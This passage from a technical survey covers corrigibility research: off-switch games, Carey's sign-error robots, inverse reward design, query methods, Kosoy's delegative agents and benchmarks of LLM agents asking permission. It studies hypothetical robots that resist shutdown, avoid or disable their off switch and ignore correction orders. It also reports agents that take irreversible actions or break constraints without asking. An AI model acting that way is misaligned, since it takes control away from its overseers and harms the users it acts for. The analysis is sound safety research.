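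Cooperative games are usually extremely hard to solve when the players have different information. Here, however, the only difference is that one player knows θ and the other doesn't. The paper proves that the game therefore reduces to a single-agent decision problem, and that the robot can act optimally knowing only the current state and its posterior over θ.

The game gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02, but the robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also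 tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Robots had lower regret after seeing demonstrations chosen to teach than after seeing demonstrations chosen to earn the most reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the human's best strategy therefore depends on what the robot currently believes as well as on her own goal.

Once the human has left and the robot can get no more evidence, its best policy is to act as if the average of its beliefs about the reward were the truth. Uncertainty about the reward therefore gives an agent a reason to hold back only while someone can still give it more evidence.

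### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but has only a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, which has expected value E[U], or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

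A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U in the first case and 0 in the second, which is max(U, 0), and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 whatever U turns out to be, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Its advantage over the better of the two is

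Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }.

The first term is the expected good the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the expected harm it would do by acting at once. If the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, Δ is positive and the robot strictly prefers to wait.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. Deferring has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot would therefore defer even if asking reduced its reward by up to 6.

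Suppose the prior gives −20 a weight of only 0.001. Acting is then worth 9.97 and deferring 9.99, so the robot acts without asking if asking would reduce the reward by more than 0.02. It does this even when the true value is −20 and the human would have pressed the switch. When the robot expects the action to do good on balance, the value of asking is the harm multiplied by its prior probability, so a robot that gives the harm no weight gains nothing by asking, even if asking doesn't reduce the reward.

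Waiting also has value only because the human's choice depends on U. If the robot models her as a random part of the environment that lets the action go ahead with some fixed probability, waiting leads to either acting or switching off at random, so its expected value can't be higher than that of the better option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which may also switch a robot off but provides no information about the value of its plans.

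Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't fix this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate a robot that serves customers with varying preferences and gets a noisy signal of what each one wants. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior. Beyond that point, extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of available actions.

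### A human who makes mistakes

The theorem assumes that the human never presses the switch by mistake. The same paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's choice would tell it very little.

The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human must be for it to defer. Using the numbers above, suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the stakes. With a prior of 0.3 on −20, deferring is worth 7 − 13e, so the robot still defers if she errs up to 46% of the time. With a prior of 0.001, deferring is worth 9.99 − 10.01e, and the robot stops deferring once she errs more than about once in five hundred decisions.

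In the paper's own model of error, the human is more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices carry information, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions about belief and error typically unrealistic and solves the game for arbitrary ones, finding that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

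The game also lasts for only one decision. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends it to a hundred rounds. (An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, and CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) One action gives a reward of −1 per round and another gives +1, but the robot doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action was bad, but the other might be good for the remaining 99 rounds, so it ignores the order and proposes that one next. The post restores obedience in this example by also letting the human answer "wait". A rational human who wants the second action would then say "wait", so the robot can infer from a shutdown order that no other action is worth trying.

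Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. In their game, the robot can learn about U only through the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### Carey's sign error

In all these games, the robot's model of the problem is correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens when the programmers have made a mistake.

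In Carey's game, the human recommends actions and the robot decides whether to follow them. A safe action earns 1. A risky action earns 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it earns either 2 or −50. The human knows θ. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky action earns 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The risky action therefore looks better to this robot than the safe one, whatever θ is. The robot is still unsure about θ and still treats the human's recommendations as evidence about it, but no recommendation could change its decision.

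In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ = 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the expected result by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as it can, the game is worth about −1 to the human. Adding a shutdown button makes no difference, because the faulty robot expects to lose by obeying it.

Carey then tries several repairs.

- If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe action first and a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the human can press the button, the faulty robot does so.
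- The programmers can reward the robot for shutting down. In the conference version of the paper, Carey (2018) sets this reward at 100. Now the robot shuts down whether or not it is faulty, and the human gets nothing.
- They can set the reward for shutting down equal to whatever the robot expected to earn by continuing. The robot should then be indifferent to the button, so a trifle decides the matter. If avoiding the button costs the robot 0.01, it lets the human shut it down. If avoiding the button gains it 0.01, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button and the human loses 50.

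Carey notes that, with only trivial changes to the examples, a wrong prior causes the same trouble as a sign error. A robot with a wrong prior is still pursuing the intended reward, whereas one with a sign error arguably isn't. Suppose the robot that gives −20 a weight of 0.001 can decide for itself whether to obey, and believes that the human gives the wrong order 1% of the time. When she orders it to stop, its probability for −20 rises from 0.1% to only about 9%, so it concludes that she has probably made a mistake. Acting still looks worth about 7.3, so it carries on. A second order would stop it if it regarded her errors as independent, but if its prior had given −20 no weight, it would carry on however many times she ordered it to stop.

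One earlier proposal has the robot test its model by obeying for a trial period, then acting on its own only if the model has predicted the human's choices well. Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and assigns both the same label. The human chooses the good action every time, so the robot scores its predictions as perfect, starts acting on its own, and performs the bad action.

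Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on as little of the system as possible, ideally a small module whose code people can verify. The rest of the system would need to have no incentive to remove or evade that module, even if the system's prior and reward function are wrong. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the result more mildly, saying that a robot may resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is not appropriately specified.

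### What the defenders reply

A co-author of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies to Carey in the comments that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly. To the co-author's knowledge, the inventors of assistance games never claimed to have solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. The co-author adds that strict corrigibility may not be desirable, since a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug would be useless. They would prefer a robot that asks only when it is really unsure, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated.

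Carey doubts that condition. The co-author concedes the point when discussing what critics call the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that has learned everything it can about people's wishes has no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer. This may be fine if it has learned them perfectly, but an AI that has wrongly become certain that you love vanilla ice cream won't believe you when you ask for chocolate, and may attribute the request to a bias.

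Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this dispute between Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its example is an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. Such an AI might ask people which colour they like, but it has no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

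Another commenter points to standard remedies for a wrong model, such as including many different models or using methods that don't fix the number of parameters in advance. These would make the agent more likely to assign the true reward some probability. But reasoning over all possible worlds and reward functions is intractable, as Carey says, so a real system has to approximate, and its approximations can leave out the true reward.

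### Larger assistance games

For years, researchers could test such arguments only on toy problems. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds with tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* aims to solve games with about 10^400 possible goals. Identifying one of 10^400 equally likely goals takes about 1,330 bits of information, compared with a little over three bits for one of ten. The human's behaviour can't supply all of that information unless the prior already captures much of the structure in what people want, so the robot depends more heavily on its prior at this scale.

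In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for assistance games repeated over T steps. The human sees a hidden state of the world, and the assistant sees only the human's actions. Regret is the shortfall from a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward the best pair of policies would have earned, and it grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per step falls from 0.1 after ten thousand steps to about 0.03 after a million. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

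This shows that human and assistant can learn to cooperate with a manageable amount of computation, which earlier work had not established. But 63% is a lenient safety standard. In the attic example, the best policy earns 1 per step if the owners want the attic empty and 0.5 if they don't, so the thresholds are about 0.63 and 0.32. A robot that never asks, and clears the attic at the outset with probability 0.3, has an expected reward of 0.65 per step in the first case and 0.35 in the second. It meets both thresholds despite a 30% chance of irreversibly removing things that the owners wanted to keep. The new algorithms may do far better than this, but their guarantee doesn't establish that they do.

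### The written reward as evidence

An off switch is useful only while someone is there to press it, but designers often write a reward function, test the robot in a few settings and leave it to work alone. Inverse reward design, a 2017 method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is meant for such robots.

The method describes each path the robot might take by its features, such as how many steps it spends on dirt or grass. A reward function is a list of weights on these features. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote down and w a guess at the weights she intended. The robot works out the features φ̃ that it would collect, on average, by following w̃ in the training environment. Its posterior is then

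P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

The term w·φ̃ is the value, according to w, of the behaviour that the written reward w̃ produced in training. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function the designer might have written. A guess w therefore gains weight if, according to w, w̃ was a good choice compared with the alternatives. The constant β represents how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing reward functions.

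If the training environment contained no lava, no reward function could have led the robot onto lava there, so the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the robot's posterior over it equals its prior. The robot therefore learns nothing from the value the designer gave lava, whether it was 0 or anything else.

Computing Z(w) exactly is infeasible because it requires solving a planning problem for every alternative reward function. The paper either approximates Z(w) by sampling or treats φ̃ as if it came from expert demonstrations and runs inverse reinforcement learning. In the second method, β determines the assumed number of demonstrations.

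The posterior still doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward drives across the lava as if it were neutral ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and choose the path ξ whose worst case is best:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

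A stricter version takes the worst case separately at each step. It was considerably more robust, because the sample only has to include one pessimistic guess for each kind of terrain, while the path-wide version requires a single guess that is pessimistic about all of them.

To plan for the worst case, the designers must also choose what scores 0. If they define the features so that one of two actions scores 0 under every guess about the reward, the robot will take that action unless the other scores above 0 under every guess. The zero point therefore determines what the robot does when it is too unsure. If the starting state scores 0, the robot stays where it is. If the average behaviour from training scores 0, it tries to do what it would have done in training. This second choice worked best in the paper's preliminary comparison.

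### Lavaland

The 2017 experiments took place in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot had to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, a terrain the designer had forgotten about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared their robot with one that took the written reward literally.

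The experiment had four versions. In the first, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In the second, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In the two harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava and saw each cell as a list of 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one of the harder versions, the written reward came from fitting a linear function to 1,000 samples of these three known terrains. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as one of the three, and the reward depended on the label.

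The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in the two simple versions, and did about as well with the linear function. With the classifier, both robots did considerably worse. The classifier had to give each lava cell a label, and with many cells on the map, it was fairly likely to label at least one as the target. This also made it harder for the cautious robot to estimate how unsure it should be.

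The experiment doesn't show how much the inference contributed. It compared the method only with a robot that took its reward literally, and a simple rule against entering unfamiliar terrain might also have kept a robot out of the lava. The method also assumes that the prior gives weight to something close to the intended reward. In the paper's example of how this fails, a robot sees terrain only as colour values, and probably no linear function of those values comes close to what the designer wants.

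The robot's caution also makes it avoid things it doesn't recognize, even good ones. It would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, just as it avoids lava, because some of its guesses about the reward give the gold a negative weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would have to ask the designer about such doubts. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later built on their method.

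## Asking about the reward before acting

A robot that avoids everything it doesn't recognise will miss the pot of gold, but it could describe the gold and ask whether anyone wants it. In the off-switch game, the human only allows or stops one proposed action. An answer about the reward itself is useful for longer, because the robot can apply it whenever the same kind of outcome comes up again.

Most methods for learning from human feedback have people rate what the agent has already done. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, point out that such an agent has to visit an unsafe state before anyone can tell it that the state is unsafe. Their examples are a robot driving into a ditch and an embarrassing email sent to one's boss.

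### Questions about behaviour that never happened

In 2019, researchers at DeepMind and Berkeley proposed a way round this called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation"). *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the user knows the rewards and the unsafe states, and that the agent starts out knowing neither these nor how the world works. Answering questions takes effort from the user, so the agent should ask informative ones. The method has five steps.

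1. The system learns a model of the world from recorded data. One part generates plausible starting states, and the other predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. It uses this model to invent behaviours, adjusting each one by gradient descent until it serves one of four aims (described below).
3. The user watches the invented behaviour and gives a reward to each transition from one state to the next.
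4. The system trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict these rewards. It then goes back to the second step, and continues until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
5. Only now does an agent act in the world. It plans ahead with the world model and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward, so it can foresee the ditch without ever having been in one.

The first aim is to maximise disagreement within the ensemble, which finds the behaviours whose labels would be most informative. In a car-racing game, this made the car drive to the edge of the road and slow down. The second is to maximise predicted reward, which reveals behaviour whose reward the networks overestimate and which an agent would otherwise exploit. The third is to minimise predicted reward, which made the car leave the road as fast as possible and gave the user unsafe states to label. The fourth is to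 maximise novelty, regardless of predicted reward. According to Leike and Reddy, the usefulness of each aim depends on the task and on how much data the system already has. The system also has to balance informative behaviours against realistic ones, and the best balance varies between tasks.

The main safety experiment was a simple navigation task on a square, with the goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training, the agent started at the lower left, so methods that learn by acting found the goal immediately and never came across the trap. During testing, the agent started at the upper right.

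With few queries, the ReQueST agent crashed in about 90% of test runs. As the number of queries grew, its crash rate fell to zero, while agents trained by the older methods kept crashing in 70% to 90% of runs. ReQueST's success rate fluctuated between about 60% and 80%, and an agent trained on randomly generated behaviour never reached the goal. Since ReQueST no longer crashed, a sizeable share of its runs must have ended neither in the trap nor at the goal. The early crash rate shows that the method is safe only if the user answers enough queries before deploying the agent.

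The experiment leaves open where safe data for the world model would come from. Leike and Reddy suggest random behaviour or safe demonstrations by an expert. Random behaviour may end in the ditch, causing the harm during data collection. Safe demonstrations avoid this, but they contain little about what lies beyond the roadside, so the model has to extrapolate where accuracy matters most. The navigation task avoided the problem because the researchers programmed its dynamics model by hand, and its users were also simulated. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, in *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, later scaled the method to complex 3D environments and reported that it works with feedback entirely from real people.

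ReQueST also needs a user who can recognise danger in an imagined scene. The owners of the house can say whether they would like an empty attic, but they can't say whether the attic floor will bear the robot's weight. If the world model wrongly predicts that it will, they will approve a plan that causes the robot to fall through the floor.

### What a question costs

ReQueST gives no rule for when another question stops being worth the user's time. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) include a penalty for asking in the problem itself. They criticise assistance games for assuming that the human and the robot both know how the world works, and study an agent that must learn about the world and the human at the same time.

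The model is a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options called arms. The agent has two kinds of action.

- It can pull arm a. The outcome is 1 with probability φₐ and 0 otherwise. The pull earns θₐ if the outcome is 1 and 1 − θₐ if it is 0, where θₐ is how much the human likes outcome 1 from that arm.
- It can query the human about arm a. This earns −1, and the answer is yes with probability θₐ.

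The agent sees outcomes and answers but never any reward. Its prior treats every value of φₐ and θₐ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. An arm's expected reward is φₐθₐ + (1 − φₐ)(1 − θₐ), which is high when the arm usually does what the human likes. If φₐ is 0.9, the arm is worth 0.82 when θₐ is 0.9 and only 0.18 when θₐ is 0.1. Regret over T steps is

Σ E[R* − R],

where R is the reward on each step and R* is the expected reward of the best arm.

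Learning φₐ, even perfectly, doesn't help an agent that never asks. It still considers θₐ as likely to be 0.9 as 0.1, so it expects a reward of 0.5 from every arm, however often it has pulled it. With 16 arms, the best typically yields about 0.8 per step. The agent therefore loses about 0.3 per step, and its regret is linear in T.

Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, makes this mistake. The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and takes the best action under that hypothesis, so it chooses each action with the probability that the action is best given the evidence so far. This works very well in ordinary bandits, where regret grows only as √T, because the agent tries arms that might be the best and the results show how good they are. But a query always earns −1 and a pull never earns less than 0, so a query is never the best action under any hypothesis, and the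 agent never asks.

Another approach is to explore first and exploit later. The agent gathers as much information as it can for τ steps, then always takes the action that looks best. Jeon and Van Roy compare this to current practice with language models, in which companies collect human feedback during training and then deploy the model. They prove that regret is again linear in T, because however long the agent explores, there is some chance that the wrong arm looks best at the end, and the agent then keeps choosing that arm forever. The agent also explores unpromising arms as much as promising ones, so the regret from exploration grows with the number of arms.

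The theorem holds for a τ chosen without regard to T. A designer who knows T, the number of steps the agent will run, can do better. After n samples of each unknown quantity, the agent's estimates are off by about 1/√n. If τ grows as T^(2/3), the agent loses reward on the order of T^(2/3) while exploring. The remaining errors reduce reward by about T^(−1/3) on each of up to T steps, which also adds up to T^(2/3). The total loss therefore grows more slowly than T.

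Asking at regular intervals also leads to linear regret, because each question adds to the regret and the agent never stops asking. But one question every thousand steps adds only 0.001 to 0.002 per step, and a cautious designer might gladly accept that forever, especially if the owners could change their minds.

### Information-directed sampling

Jeon and Van Roy's solution is information-directed sampling, a method that Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014. At each step, the agent minimises the ratio

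Γ = (E[R* − R])² / I,

where I is the information that the agent expects the step to give it about φ and θ. The numerator is the square of the reward it expects to lose on that step. A costly action can therefore be the right choice if it is informative enough. The best choice may be a random mixture of actions, but it never needs more than two.

The proof first shows that any agent's regret is at most the square root of the sum of its expected ratios, multiplied by the square root of the total information it gains. For information-directed sampling, the ratios add up to at most 33√(|A|T³), where |A| counts the arms and the queries together. The information gained in T steps is less than |A| ln(4T). Multiplying the two square roots gives

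regret ≤ √(33 ln(4T)) × |A|^(3/4) × T^(3/4).

This bound is sublinear, but its constants are large. With 16 arms and 16 queries, it exceeds 2T, more than any agent could lose, until T reaches about a billion. It also grows as T^(3/4), faster than the T^(2/3) of an exploration phase tuned to a known T. The method seems to do much better than its bound. In simulations with 16 arms, averaged over ten random problems, its regret grew roughly as √T, and Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that this is the true rate. The agents that explored first tried every action 100 or 500 times and still often failed to identify the best arm.

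None of this makes the agent safe, because regret here includes only losses that don't carry over to later steps. A bad pull loses at most 1 and leaves every arm available, so the model contains no traps. The ratio Γ also covers only one step, so it would leave out any later losses caused by an irreversible pull.

With this method, the agent acts before it asks. At first, a pull and a query provide the same amount of information, because φₐ and θₐ have the same prior, and the pull costs less. The agent therefore queries the human only once more pulls would provide little information. A rough calculation for 16 arms suggests that it pulls each arm 20 to 30 times before its first query. This is sensible when a wrong pull loses a little reward, but if one of the arms permanently cleared the attic, the boxes would be gone before the agent asked about them.

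The regret is also Bayesian, meaning it is averaged over the prior, so harm to a person with unusual wishes counts for little, and harm to anyone else counts only if θ reflects it.

### Whether language-model agents ask

Agents built on language models now delete files and send messages for their users, so they also have to decide when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios. Each scenario included an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios in each of 48 matched pairs were meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the instruction was to clean up generated files, and the proposed action was either to move a thumbnail to the Trash or to delete it permanently.

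When the models merely judged the proposed action, making it irreversible lowered the rate at which they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered it by anything from 0 to 65 points. (These figures are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs on reversibility and stakes turned out to change something else as well.)

The models then had to carry out the tasks from the 48 scenarios with simulated tools. They could ask the user at any point, but each asked less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tool runs by asking the user. The reason is unclear from this comparison because the second test also hid the proposed action, changed the response format and never mentioned permission. Still, a model's stated caution is poor evidence of how often it will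 check with its user.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while choosing at random whether to act would achieve at most 25%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. They were no more careful when the task would change something in the world than when it only called for a report.

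Some agents also asked too late. Seven of the models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In the scenarios where the problem came to light only during the task, the agent had seen the evidence and gone ahead anyway in 74% of the failures, so more information would not have helped in those cases.

Whether agents ask also depends on what is missing from the instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each one ambiguous or left them out. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context), for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and kept to the original constraints, including any it had not been told about. Requests for clarification got no reply, so they estimated the value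 of an answer by substituting results from runs with full instructions.

| What the instructions left out | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Estimated gain from the agents' requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

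An agent that isn't told its goal gets stuck and sometimes asks. An agent that isn't told its constraints rarely asks, and it finishes as often as it would with full instructions but breaks the rules nearly every time. These violations matter even though nobody mentioned the rules, because an agent that is unsure of the intended reward is always in this position and can do serious harm even when nothing in the task goes wrong. Averaged over the six kinds of incomplete instruction, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

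Explicit instructions help considerably. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that most agents have a strong "compulsion to act". It also found that telling them they may quit a risky or ambiguous task made them much safer with little loss of helpfulness. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule about when to ask, they averaged 97% or better across the cases where they should act and those where they should ask. But a rule covers only the cases its author thought of, so it can miss cases like the one in Lavaland, where the designer didn't anticipate lava.

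## Delegative reinforcement learning: handing risky choices to an advisor

Nobody can list every dangerous case in advance, so an agent has to decide for itself when to get help. Kosoy's agents do this by comparing their hypotheses. If an action looks best under one hypothesis but could be a trap under another, the agent delegates the decision to an advisor, a human who acts in its place rather than answering questions. The advisor's action affects the world just as if the agent had taken it, and the agent observes both the action and its result.

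In Kosoy's first version of this setting, from 2017, the agent could not see the reward and the advisor had to be highly competent. In the 2019 paper, the agent sees its reward, and the advisor can be far less competent as long as she never enters a trap.

### When only the advisor knows the reward

In Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent doesn't know how the world works or which outcomes bring reward, but the advisor knows both. This makes the setting a special case of an assistance game. Each hypothesis describes the world, the reward and the advisor's behaviour together, so the agent can learn what people want by watching what they do. Mentee can't do this because its beliefs about the world are independent of its beliefs about its mentor.

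Suppose the robot with the full attic delegates once a day, and the owner either clears the attic or does the ordinary cleaning. Kosoy assumes that the advisor's most likely action is always a best one. If the owner wanted the attic empty, clearing it would be her best action, so she would clear it with a probability of at least one half each day. Each day she leaves the boxes alone therefore at least halves the odds that she wants them gone. If the odds start even, they are below one in a thousand after ten such days.

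The exact assumption is that the advisor's probability of taking an action a satisfies

P(a) ≤ exp(−β × L(a)) × P(a*),

where a* is her most likely action and L(a) is the value she gives up by taking a. The scale is such that the value of the whole future lies between 0 and 1. The constant β measures how rational she is. It has to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the horizon, roughly the number of steps the agent cares about.

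Kosoy illustrates this with three actions. One leads to a trap that gives a reward of 0 forever, one wastes a single step, and one gives a reward of 1. Suppose the horizon is 1,000 steps and β is 100, which is 1,000^(2/3). Entering the trap loses nearly all the value, so the advisor does it with probability at most about e^(−100). Wasting a step loses only a thousandth of the value, so she may do that about 90% as often as she takes the rewarded action. An agent that always delegated to her would almost certainly never enter the trap, but it would earn only about half the attainable reward. Kosoy's agent observes which action she prefers and then takes it every time.

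A reader of the post worked out where the exponent 2/3 comes from. The agent acts alone when it expects this to lose less than 1/(β t^(1/3)), so these losses add up to at most about t^(2/3)/β over t steps. It delegates on at most about t^(2/3) steps, and the advisor's imperfect choice loses about 1/β each time, which also adds up to at most about t^(2/3)/β. Both losses vanish only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

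The main theorem covers any countable set of hypotheses that includes the true one. As the horizon grows, the agent's shortfall from the best attainable value goes to zero. The post also proves that if some policy can achieve this, so can a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior gives weight to every hypothesis. If the agent kept falling short under a hypothesis with weight w, its average value over the prior would drop by w times the shortfall. A policy that succeeds under every hypothesis would then eventually have a higher average, which contradicts the agent's optimality.

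This is why a dogmatic prior is less of a problem here than for AIXI. Under the dogmatic hypothesis, the advisor would also follow the policy it prescribes, so the agent expects delegating to her to be safe. If she does something else and nothing terrible happens, the agent can rule out the hypothesis. How long that takes still depends on the prior.

Kosoy concedes that no real advisor knows the true world. If the advisor is also uncertain, and the agent's prior treats the advisor's beliefs as well calibrated, the agent ends up performing as well as possible, judged by those beliefs. For example, if the owners advising the agent think the attic floor has a one in ten chance of collapsing, the agent adopts that estimate, and its guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate.

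### An advisor who errs at random

A commenter asked how such an agent can avoid traps. An advisor who only prefers better actions still takes every action with some probability, including the fatal one. If the agent has a fixed chance p of entering a trap, its regret is about pT, which is linear in T.

Kosoy replied that the advisor's chance of entering a trap, p(t), depends on the horizon t. Both the agent and the advisor follow a different policy for each horizon, and p(t) goes to zero as the horizon grows, so the expected loss p(t) × t grows more slowly than t. The commenter paraphrased this as the advisor becoming more careful as the loss from the trap rises.

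The commenter then asked why the agent wouldn't always delegate, given that there is always a chance that some action is infinitely bad. Kosoy answered that discounting keeps every loss finite. Even in the worst trap, the agent loses at most the whole value of the future, so it can accept a risk that shrinks towards zero.

These replies settle the mathematics, but they require an unusual advisor. Someone who makes a fatal mistake once in a million decisions, however much is at stake, doesn't satisfy the assumption. Over a horizon of a billion steps, the agent may delegate about a million times, and such an advisor will probably have made a fatal mistake by then.

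### A merely sane advisor

In October 2017 Kosoy published a second version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, and the 2019 paper refines it. The world now has finitely many states, and the agent sees its reward. Kosoy calls the advisor ε-sane if she meets two conditions in every state:

- She never takes an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run, so she never enters a trap.
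- She takes an action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent with a probability greater than ε.

With an ε of 0.01, the advisor may waste nearly 99% of her steps, as long as the wasted steps are harmless. But the condition on traps is now stricter, because she must take fatal actions with probability zero. Someone who takes a fatal action once in a million decisions isn't ε-sane for any ε.

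Requiring less competence from the advisor slows the guaranteed learning, with the regret bound now growing as T^(3/4) rather than T^(2/3). The agent also no longer learns from the advisor what people want, because all hypotheses in the 2019 theorem share one reward function over states and differ only in where actions lead and how the advisor behaves. A robot that gets no feedback on whether its owners are pleased would still need the earlier version.

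The proof in the October version assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state, and discards any that aren't. Cohen objected to this step. He was surprised to find no mention of ergodicity, and thought the result seemed to apply only to ergodic worlds. But ergodicity also requires that the agent can get back from each state, which the proof doesn't assume. The step discards only states the agent could never have visited, so it keeps every trap the agent could enter.

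### How the agent decides when to delegate

The 2019 agent starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, each pairing a guess about the world with a guess about the advisor. Its five-step algorithm adds a safety check to posterior sampling, a form of Thompson sampling over whole worlds.

1. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, and works out the best long-run policy for it.
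2. It follows this policy for an interval of m steps, so that a plan has time to pay off or to show that it doesn't.
3. Before each action, it consults every hypothesis that still has weight. If the advisor might take this action in the current state under all of them, the agent takes it. If she would never take it under even one of them, the agent delegates.
4. It updates its posterior on the new state and, if it delegated, on the advisor's action.
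5. It discards every hypothesis whose posterior has fallen below a threshold η. If it was following one of these, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the check in step 3, and delegates when there is none.

Step 3 makes the agent safe without requiring it to know where the traps are. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so anything she might do is safe. The drawback is that the agent also delegates when the advisor would avoid an action merely out of habit.

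The separate check also gives the agent a reason to ask whenever its hypotheses disagree, even if none of them recommends asking. In Jeon and Van Roy's bandit, Thompson sampling gave the agent no reason to ask.

Without step 5, a hypothesis with a posterior probability of one in a billion could force the agent to delegate forever. Discarding such hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks.

### Two worlds again

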